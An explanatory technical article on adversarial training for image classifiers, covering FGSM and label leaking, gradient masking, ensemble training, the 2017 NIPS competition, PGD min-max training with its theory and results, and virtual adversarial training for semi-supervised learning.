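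Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 percentage points, although it had raised it on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces overfitting. This helps when labelled data are scarce, but ImageNet networks still make many errors on their own training images, so a further constraint can lower accuracy. Adversarial training worked better with larger networks. A deeper version lost 0.6 points of clean accuracy and reached 74.4% accuracy under the one-step attack.

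Kurakin and colleagues tried to fix this by training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation, significantly reduced accuracy on clean inputs and did not make the network robust. They thought much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues made multi-step training work on MNIST the following year.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly classified 87.0% of attacked images at ε = 16, but only 76.6% of clean ones. An attack cannot really make images easier to recognise, so something in the test had to be wrong.

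Kurakin and colleagues traced the problem to FGSM's use of the correct label, y, to compute the perturbation. A single step produces a simple, predictable pattern, so the network can learn during training which patterns go with which labels. It then classifies the image by the perturbation instead of by the object in the picture. The researchers called this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it.

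The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. Accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on adversarial images at ε = 16 when both training and testing used the one-step least-likely-class method. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

For testing, Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label in FGSM with the network's own most probable label. In training, this substitution raised accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16 only from 36.7% to 40.0%, while using the least-likely class raised it to 72.2%. They also checked the MNIST network from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" and found that it leaked at most 79 labels in 10,000 test digits. That was too few to hide the errors the attack caused, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

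Label leaking inflated some scores, but it can't explain the failure against repeated steps, because the attack used to train the main network didn't use true labels.

### Do iterative examples transfer?

Kurakin and colleagues also took attacked images that fooled the network they were made on and tested them on another network. With two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting weights, 56% of the FGSM examples that fooled the first copy also fooled the second at ε = 16, compared with 46% for the basic iterative method and 13% for the iterative least-likely-class method. The researchers suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the weights of the network used to make them. If so, an attacker without access to the model would have to rely mainly on one-step attacks, which the trained network resisted.

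This argument depends on which substitute model the attacker uses. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found that iterative examples transfer well between networks trained by the same method. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, an adversarially trained network correctly classified 55.8% of iterative examples made on an ordinary network, but only 28.5% of those made on another adversarially trained one. When examples made on one ordinary network were tested on another, iterative examples reduced accuracy to 2.7%, compared with 16.2% for FGSM examples.

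### How training can hide the gradient

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why one-step training fails. The training loss depends on the attack's output, and the attack depends on the network's own gradient. Training can therefore reduce the loss in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no perturbation within the budget raises the loss much, or its gradient can become misleading, so that the one-step attack finds only harmless perturbations. In the second case:

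loss at the one-step example ≪ highest loss within the budget

Training cannot distinguish between these outcomes because it never measures the right-hand side. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer helps an attacker find them.

Tramèr and colleagues examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 from the ImageNet experiment. The one-step attack achieved about 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an ordinary network, but only 7% on the trained one. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions also fell from 0.13 to 0.02, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The average gradient was larger in the trained network, so the loss surface had not simply become flat. When they plotted the loss around an image, they found sharp curves close to it, so the slope at the image was a poor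 predictor of the loss further away.

Attacks computed on other networks avoided this problem. At a budget of 16/256, the trained network's error was 26.6% under a one-step attack that used its own gradient, but 36.3% under one computed on Inception v4. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the transferred attack was stronger, which is a sign of gradient masking.

A more direct test was to move away from the sharply curved region before computing the gradient. Their random-start attack first takes a random step of size α and then uses the rest of the budget for an FGSM step:

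x′ = x + α sign(random normal noise)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) sign(∇ₓJ(x′, y))

With α = ε/2 and the least-likely class as the target, adding a random first step raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. The attack still computes only one gradient. An attack with two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so the random first step was more effective against this network than one that followed the gradient. On an ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps caused the higher error, 86.3% compared with 80.0% for the attack with a random first step.

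Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and saved its weights every 100 batches. Within one interval, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and the ten-step attack fell from 0.82 to zero. Researchers call this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it to the network treating the perturbation as a trigger, much as in label leaking.

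Tramèr and colleagues added a random start to the training attack, but this did not solve the problem. Their MNIST network correctly classified over 90% of random-start examples but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step attack. According to *SORA*, Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that random starts can prevent this failure, which revived interest in one-step training.

### Ensemble adversarial training

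Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which each batch's perturbations come either from the network being trained or from one of several trained networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken attacks from the fixed networks by distorting its own gradient, so it has to learn to classify those examples correctly.

They tested the trained networks with attacks computed on other networks that had played no part in training. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger ImageNet classifier, the highest error under any of these attacks fell from 34.5% with standard adversarial training to 27.0%, while error on clean images rose slightly, from 19.8% to 20.2%. For Inception v3, the highest error under attack fell from 40.8% to about 34%, and error on clean images rose from 22.0% to around 24%.

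The improvement was limited to transferred attacks. Iterative and random-start attacks that used the network's own gradients caused about as many errors as before. Tramèr and colleagues left out attackers who query the network and estimate its gradient from the probabilities it returns. They proved a bound on the error under future black-box attacks, but it holds only if those attacks resemble the ones used in training.

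### The 2017 competition

Researchers usually tested their own defences, and had little reason to look hard for an attack that would break them. Google Brain therefore organised a contest at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest. Teams entered 91 attacks meant to cause any wrong label, 65 meant to cause a chosen one, and 107 defences. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 secret images, with L∞ perturbation limits ranging from 4/255 to 16/255. Attackers could not query the defences.

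A team from Tsinghua University won both attack tracks by adding momentum to the basic iterative method. Instead of following only the latest gradient, the attack keeps a running total:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ/‖∇ₓJ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α sign(gₜ₊₁)

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total to keep, and the team used μ = 1 when any wrong label counted as success. Momentum steadies the direction of the steps, which makes the attack less likely to overfit to one network. The team also attacked eight networks at once by averaging their outputs. Their entry fooled the defences 78% of the time, compared with 35% for the organisers' FGSM baseline. This undercut the hope that attackers without access to a model would be limited to one-step attacks. Momentum has since become common in transfer attacks, according to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), and computing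 gradients on transformed copies of the image improves transfer further.

The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 won the first development round with a score of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then released the model, so other teams could study its gradients. It came 56th in the final with 77.3%, but many of the best defences were built on it. The runner-up randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the released model, and scored 92.4%.

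The Tsinghua team also won the defence track, using a neural network that removed perturbations from images before classification. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% under the most damaging attack. The highest worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that finished 24th, while the ensemble-trained model's worst-case accuracy was 1.9%. These worst-case figures are upper limits on true robustness, because the contest tested only the attacks that teams had submitted.

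## What does projected gradient descent add, and how does training against it work?

Training against one-step attacks can fail to lower the highest loss within the perturbation budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trained networks to minimise that highest loss, using projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for it. PGD takes repeated small gradient steps from a random starting point. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these networks kept much of their accuracy even against repeated-step attacks that used the networks' own gradients.

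### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on clean images small. Mądry and colleagues posed a different problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation, in brackets, is the attack. It holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to make the average of this highest loss as small as possible.

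The idea of minimising the worst-case loss is much older than deep learning. In 1939 and 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation uses the same principle for problems with uncertain data, where the goal is to find the solution that does best when the data take their worst allowed values.

Earlier kinds of adversarial training roughly approximate this scheme. FGSM, for example, solves the inner problem exactly if the loss is linear. In 2015, two groups applied min-max objectives to neural networks, but both relied on one-step attacks. One reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on the 0–1 scale. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this accuracy is impossible against a full attack, because anyone who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey.

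A small worst-case loss would guarantee robustness. When the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that this probability is above one half, so the network chooses the correct label. If an image's highest loss within the budget is below 0.69, no allowed perturbation can change the label, including one found by a future attack. If this highest loss averaged 0.1 over a set of images, at most about 14% of them (0.1/0.69) could be vulnerable.

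However, the guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and an attack gives only the highest loss it has found. So PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss and an upper bound on robust accuracy. Its usefulness for training and testing depends on how close the loss it finds is to the maximum.

### The steps of PGD

For an L∞ budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel.
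2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
3. Move each pixel by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region by moving any pixel that has gone more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed one, and clip it to the legal range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Apart from its random start, PGD is the basic iterative method that Kurakin and colleagues had used. It is called "descent" because gradient ascent on the loss is the same as gradient descent on its negative.

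A one-dimensional example shows why small steps help. Suppose a perturbation δ between −1 and 1 adds δ − δ² to the loss. The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM takes the largest allowed step, to δ = 1, where the extra loss is 1 − 1 = 0. An attack that starts at 0 and takes steps of 0.25 reaches 0.25 and then 0.5. The slope there is zero, so the attack stops with an extra loss of 0.25, the maximum.

Starting from −0.6, steps of 0.25 reach 0.4, overshoot the maximum to 0.65 and then alternate between those two points. The extra loss at 0.4 is 0.24, slightly below the maximum, and smaller steps would get closer.

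To train a network against PGD, the program runs the attack on every image in the batch using the current weights, replaces the clean images with the attacked ones and updates the weights as usual. Mądry and colleagues used one random start per image in each pass through the data, since each image would get a new start in the next pass. Every PGD step needs its own gradient computation, so training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

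### How close does PGD get to the maximum?

The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima within the budget, and gradient steps could stop at a poor one. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. They started from 100,000 random points around each image and continued until the loss stopped rising.

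For each image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. The loss dipped along the line between maxima, which confirmed that they were separate peaks. PGD therefore found many different perturbations that were about equally damaging. The peaks were much lower for adversarially trained networks.

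Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They called such an attacker a first-order adversary and compared the idea to cryptography, where a system need only resist attackers with limited computing power. If the conjecture is right, a network that resists PGD will also resist other first-order attacks.

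The restarts support this conjecture but can't prove it. All 100,000 runs used the same method, so they could all miss a narrow peak, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. Runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they cause an error. On their trained MNIST network, accuracy under a 40-step attack fell from 93.2% with one random start to 90.4% with 20, so for some digits only certain starting points led to an error.

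Even the perturbation that truly maximises the loss may not produce an adversarial example. Suppose a network chooses among three labels, and one perturbation gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. The loss is 0.92, but the network still classifies the input correctly. Another perturbation gives the correct label 0.45 and a wrong one 0.55, which causes an error with a loss of only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss would return the first perturbation and miss the error.

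*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) therefore gives the attacker a different objective from the trainer's. For each wrong label, the attack looks for the perturbation that most raises that label's score relative to the correct label's score, and then uses the most successful of these perturbations. In a lecture of the same name, Cevher, one of the researchers, reports that on CIFAR-10 this training avoided robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on test images falls late in training.

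### Danskin's theorem

The outer minimisation needs the gradient of the highest loss with respect to the weights. The worst perturbation changes as the weights change, but Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which training can treat it as fixed when computing this gradient. Under those conditions, the gradient of the highest loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation. Training can therefore find that perturbation, add it to the image and carry out an ordinary weight update.

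Real networks fail to meet these conditions in three ways:

- **The gradient must change continuously with the weights.** Rectified linear units and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will almost never land exactly on a kink.
- **The perturbation must be a true maximum.** PGD finds only an approximate, local one. Mądry and colleagues replied that it may still be the maximum of some smaller region, and that the update then reduces the worst loss in that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply, but notes that training seems to work in practice.
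- **The maximum must be unique.** If several perturbations tie for the worst, lowering the loss at one of them may raise it at another.

Mądry and colleagues had stated a corollary that would have removed the third difficulty. They claimed that any one of the tied perturbations gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. In Cevher's counterexample, the loss is θδ, where θ is a single weight and δ is a perturbation between −1 and 1. The highest loss for a given θ is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0. If training picks δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1 and the update lowers θ, say to −0.1. The worst perturbation is now δ = −1, and the highest loss has risen to 0.1.

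The original proof showed that the worst-case loss rises when the weights move along the gradient. Its next step, that the loss falls when they move the opposite way, doesn't follow, because at a kink like the one in |θ| at θ = 0, the loss can rise in both directions.

Exact ties may be rare, but the 100,000-restart study found many separate maxima with nearly equal losses, and an update could easily change which of them is highest. Latorre and colleagues designed an update that accounts for several perturbations, and robustness on CIFAR-10 rose faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training performed better on networks with rectified linear units and batch normalisation. Current theory cannot explain this, so the case for the standard update is mainly empirical. When Mądry and colleagues used it, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

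### Larger networks and the CIFAR-10 results

A network can separate two groups of points with a simple boundary and still be vulnerable, because the boundary may pass close to some of them. Under an L∞ budget, a robust network must keep a box around each point on the correct side. This can require a much more complicated boundary, and so a larger network.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny network and repeatedly doubling its size. The first network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters (small grids of weights that slide across the image), followed by a layer of 64 units. Small networks learned to classify digits accurately under ordinary training, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks did learn under PGD training, and their loss on attacked images fell as their size increased.

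On CIFAR-10 they compared a ResNet, a standard deep image classifier, with a version ten times as wide. They trained both with ε = 8/255, using seven PGD steps of 2/255. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images.

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
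| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The networks trained with FGSM classified FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, which is a sign of label leaking. They misclassified every PGD example. PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. Extra width raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under the 20-step attack by only 2.1.

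Transferred attacks did less damage. PGD examples made on a separate copy of the wide network, trained the same way, reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, while those made on an ordinarily trained copy reduced it only to 86.0%. As in the experiments by Na and colleagues, attacks transferred better when the substitute was trained the same way as the target.

Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". Stronger attacks have since lowered the scores of many adversarially trained models, and later training methods have produced models with higher scores.

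### How the MNIST network resists attack

The MNIST results were much better. The network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a layer of 1,024 units. It trained on examples perturbed by 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.3. It classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. The same network trained only on clean digits scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under the weaker FGSM attack.

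When Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained weights, they found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so it rescaled individual pixels instead of combining neighbouring ones. Together with the constant and the rectified linear unit that follow, such a filter computes:

max(0, ax − b)

A filter that computes ReLU(ax − b) outputs zero until the pixel's value x exceeds the threshold b/a. An attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, which doesn't change the output of a filter whose threshold is above 0.3. The network had learned to make three copies of the image with different thresholds and classify those.

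This works because MNIST digits are almost black and white. Tramèr and colleagues found that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a network first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, an attacker with ε = 0.3 can therefore change at most about 6% of the rounded pixels. They added rounding to a network trained without adversarial examples, and its error under an iterative attack was at most 11.4%, close to that of the PGD-trained network.

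That comparison probably overstates how robust rounding is, because rounding hides the gradient that an iterative attack needs. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) used a wider set of attacks, including several that need no gradients. At ε = 0.3, its rounded network kept 64% accuracy, compared with 88% for Mądry's. Mądry and colleagues had also tried to build the learned features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test digit. Thresholding seems to explain much of the MNIST result, but PGD training must have contributed something more.

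Thresholding helps little on ordinary photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports that adding thresholding filters greatly improved robustness on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The 89.3% on MNIST therefore depends partly on that dataset's nearly black-and-white pixels, and the 45.8% on CIFAR-10 is a better guide to what PGD training can do for natural images.

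Thresholds also limit the conjecture about first-order adversaries. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes the MNIST network's loss as behaving like a step function, which leaves L1 and L2 gradient attacks with little slope to follow. According to Schott and colleagues, the original L2 tests with PGD found that fooling the network took a median perturbation above 5, but a gradient-free attack needed only 1.4. PGD was much more reliable for L∞ perturbations, where the strongest later attack that Schott and colleagues cite lowered accuracy only to 88.79%.

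### PGD training on ImageNet

The first PGD-trained ImageNet networks to withstand very long attacks appear to be those of Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-152 only on attacked images. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale (ε = 16), and it took 30 steps of size 1 towards a randomly chosen wrong label. It started from the clean image for 20% of batches and from a random point for the rest. Training took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

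The network's accuracy was 52.5% under a 10-step attack and 39.2% under a 2,000-step attack. The damage levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so longer attacks of this kind would probably add little. Clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 62.3%. Xie and colleagues also designed a network with extra layers that smooth out noise in its internal features. This raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack to 42.6% and clean accuracy to 65.3%.

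These figures probably overstate robustness to an attacker who will accept any wrong label. In the white-box tests, each attack aimed for a single label chosen at random from 1,000, and that label might be very unlike the true one.

The networks also did well against attacks from other teams. Xie and colleagues took the five best attacks from the 2017 competition, allowed them perturbations of up to ε = 32, twice the limit used in training, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. The PGD-trained ResNet-152 scored 43.1%, while the Tsinghua team's image-cleaning defence, which had won in 2017, scored 0.04%.

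### Why had Kurakin's iterative training failed?

Kurakin and colleagues thought their 2016 networks might have been too small to gain robustness from iterative training. They had also mixed clean and attacked images in every batch, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested several of these differences on ImageNet with a ResNet-152 and ε = 16. The table gives accuracy under a 2,000-step attack. In the last column, clean and attacked images went through separate batch normalisation layers.

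| PGD steps in training | Attacked images only | Clean and attacked images | Both, with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 31.2% |

Adding clean images to the training data nearly halved robust accuracy when training used 30-step attacks and eliminated it when training used five-step attacks. Using separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images restored most of the lost accuracy. Xie and Yuille concluded that the two kinds of image produce such different statistics inside the network that one set of normalisation layers can't work for both. When they replaced batch normalisation with a method that normalises each image separately, mixed training reached 39.0% robust accuracy. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) also reports clearly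 different statistics for clean and attacked images in a smaller network.

Kurakin and colleagues had reason to think mixing clean and attacked examples was harmless, because they had tested it with one-step attacks. Attacking every example in each batch instead of half barely changed accuracy under the one-step attack at ε = 16, from 75.4% to 75.8%, and lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3%. But one-step accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under repeated steps, so the test could not have revealed the problem.

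But mixing may not be the whole explanation. Xie and Yuille found that mixed training could still produce robust networks when ε was 8. In their one-step experiments, Kurakin and colleagues drew a random ε for each image, and their formula gives a value below 8 about 70% of the time. If they did the same in the iterative runs, most of the attacked images fell in the range where mixing does less harm. They gave attacked images less than a quarter of the total weight in the loss, which could also have weakened the training.

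The evidence that network size matters is weaker. Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 0.5 points for the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network, so depth matters more for robustness. But this gain is small beside the 18.3 points from removing clean images. Xie and colleagues' smaller ResNet-101 reached 49.7% under a 10-step attack, so a network doesn't have to be enormous to gain some robustness from PGD training.

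The most likely reasons the 2016 networks gained no robustness are that their training batches included clean images and the attacks used too few steps, though Xie and Yuille used a different network and did not rerun the 2016 experiment. Kurakin and colleagues also counted a significant loss of clean accuracy as part of the failure, while Xie and colleagues accepted a loss of 16.6 points, but this difference in standards can't explain the lack of robustness.

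## How does virtual adversarial training work without labels?

PGD training needs the correct label for every image, because the attack works by raising the loss for that label. Labelling takes human effort, so many datasets have few labels. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small labelled set together with a larger unlabelled set. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) can use adversarial perturbations in this setting because it replaces the correct label with the network's current prediction. It then penalises the largest change that a small perturbation can make to that prediction.

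Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), they tested it on larger image classifiers and compared it closely with random noise. They mainly aimed to reduce error on clean images, and robustness to attack was a secondary goal.

### From labels to predictions

VAT measures a change in prediction with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of probabilities, p and q, over the same labels, it is:

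KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the two lists are the same and positive otherwise. If a prediction shifts from 50–50 to 60–40, the divergence is 0.020. If p gives the correct label a probability of 1, the sum reduces to the negative logarithm of q's probability for that label, which is the ordinary loss. Adversarial training therefore minimises a KL divergence with the correct label as p, while VAT uses the prediction on the clean input as p.

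Let p(x, θ) be the probabilities that a network with weights θ gives for input x, and let θ̂ be a fixed copy of the current weights. The virtual adversarial perturbation is:

r_vadv = the r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε that maximises KL(p(x, θ̂) ‖ p(x + r, θ̂))

Training then minimises:

(average loss on labelled inputs) + α × (average of KL(p(x, θ̂) ‖ p(x + r_vadv, θ)) over all inputs)

The second term needs no labels, so it can cover every input. The constant α sets its weight.

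The first prediction uses the fixed weights θ̂, so the update pulls the prediction on the perturbed input towards the prediction on the clean one. Without a fixed target like this, a network could reduce the penalty to zero by making the same uniform prediction for every unlabelled image. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) saw this happen with a related method in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and their network's accuracy on clean test images stayed close to chance.

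The VAT penalty depends only on the network's outputs, so it stays the same when the same function is parameterised differently. For linear regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the penalty is ε²‖θ‖₂²/(2σ²), which has the same form as L2 weight decay. If we instead write the model so that its coefficients are the cubes of θ, VAT penalises the squared length of the vector of cubes and still favours the same function. Weight decay still penalises the squared length of θ, so it favours a different function.

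### Finding the worst direction

FGSM starts from the gradient at the clean input, but here that gradient is zero. At r = 0 the two predictions are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and has no slope. Miyato and colleagues therefore used the next term of the Taylor expansion:

KL(p(x, θ̂) ‖ p(x + r, θ̂)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to r, computed at r = 0. It describes how sharply the divergence curves upwards in each direction.

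An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue λ is the amount of stretching. A step of length ε along an eigenvector gives a divergence of about ½ε²λ. The worst step therefore follows the eigenvector u with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁:

r_vadv ≈ εu, with a penalty of about ½ε²λ₁

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so H has about 9.4 million entries, and the time needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of pixel values. Power iteration avoids this by starting with a random unit vector d, multiplying it by H, rescaling the result to length 1 and repeating. Each multiplication stretches the part of d that lies along u more than the rest, so d turns towards u unless it started perpendicular to u.

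The program never has to build H either. It can estimate Hd from the change in the gradient over a tiny distance ξ:

Hd ≈ (gradient at ξd − gradient at 0) / ξ = (gradient at ξd) / ξ

The gradient at 0 is zero, so it can be omitted, and dividing by ξ has no effect because the program then rescales d. Each power iteration therefore takes one backpropagation.

One iteration was enough in the experiments. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues inferred that λ₁ was much larger than the second eigenvalue, but warned that this may not hold for every dataset and model. Having few classes also helps. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the Hessian of a ten-class classifier has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so multiplying d by the Hessian once leaves components in at most nine of the 3,072 directions.

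### The steps of VAT

With one power iteration, a training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and a second batch that can include unlabelled ones. Compute the network's predictions on the second batch and hold them fixed.
2. Draw a random unit vector d for each image in the second batch.
3. Add ξd to the image, with ξ = 0.000001, and compute the KL divergence between the fixed prediction and the new one. Backpropagate to get its gradient g with respect to the perturbation.
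4. Rescale the gradient to length ε, which gives r = εg/‖g‖₂. (The algorithm printed in the 2017 paper leaves out ε here, but the formula behind it includes it.)
5. Add r to the image, compute the KL divergence again and backpropagate to the weights, treating r as a constant.
6. Add α times this gradient to the gradient of the ordinary loss on the labelled batch, and update the weights.

With K power iterations, each training step takes K + 2 backpropagations. For K = 1 that is three, compared with one for ordinary training and eight for seven-step PGD training.

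In step 5, the program ignores how r changes with the weights. Miyato and colleagues tried including this effect in 2015, but the extra term fluctuated so much that the penalty stopped working well.

### A worked example

Logistic regression with two inputs is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose the weights are w = (3, 4), so that ‖w‖₂ = 5, and let p be the probability of the positive class. The Hessian is:

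H = p(1 − p) wwᵀ

Its only nonzero eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖₂², and the eigenvector points along w, in the direction (0.6, 0.8). For an input on the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, the eigenvalue is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25. With ε = 0.1, the penalty is ½ × 0.01 × 6.25, or about 0.031.

The Hessian H here is the matrix with rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4). One iteration of power iteration from d = (1, 0) gives Hd = (2.25, 3), which rescales to the exact answer, (0.6, 0.8).

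A random step of the same length has an average penalty of ½ε² times the mean of the eigenvalues, 6.25 and 0. This is about 0.016, half the worst case. The gap widens with more inputs. A logistic model of a 784-pixel digit still has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the average penalty for a random step is 1/784 of the worst case.

For an input far from the boundary, with p = 0.99, the eigenvalue falls to 0.0099 × 25, or about 0.25, and the penalty falls to about 0.0012. The VAT penalty is therefore largest for inputs near the boundary and almost zero for confident predictions, much as in adversarial training of logistic regression.

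### Why smoothness helps with few labels

Unlabelled inputs are useful because the penalty pushes the boundary between classes away from them. The 2017 paper demonstrates this with a small network trained on 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points on a plane. Early in training, the boundary cut through clusters of points, and the penalty was highest there. Further training moved the boundary into the gaps between clusters, and the network gave each cluster the label of the few labelled points inside it.

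This works only if the classes form clusters with gaps between them. If two classes overlap, the same penalty can push the decision boundary away from its correct position.

Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, point out that VAT smooths predictions only within a distance ε of each input. Two images of the same class may therefore get different labels if they are more than 2ε apart. Raising ε doesn't solve this, because a large enough perturbation carries an image across the true class boundary, and VAT then trains the network to give two different classes the same label.

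### Results against random perturbation

Miyato and colleagues tested whether the direction of the perturbation matters by comparing VAT with random perturbation training. This is the same method without the power iteration, so it penalises the change in prediction after a random step of length ε. The table gives the error on clean test images.

| Dataset | Labels used | Random perturbation | VAT |
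|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 100 | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.41% | 6.83% |

VAT had a lower error than random perturbations in every comparison, and the gap was widest on MNIST with 100 labels. To allow for random perturbations being too weak, the researchers tried values of ε up to 50 for them in the fully labelled MNIST experiment, and only up to 5 for VAT.

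They also measured how much the gradient of the penalty varied from one update to the next. On MNIST, relative to its average size, it varied up to three times as much with random perturbations as with VAT, and noisier gradients make learning less stable. When they averaged nine random perturbations per update, the variation early in training was no greater than VAT's. They also used the best value of α for random perturbation training, but it still performed worse than VAT. Steadier gradients therefore explain at most part of VAT's advantage, and the rest presumably comes from smoothing the model's output in the direction where it is most sensitive.

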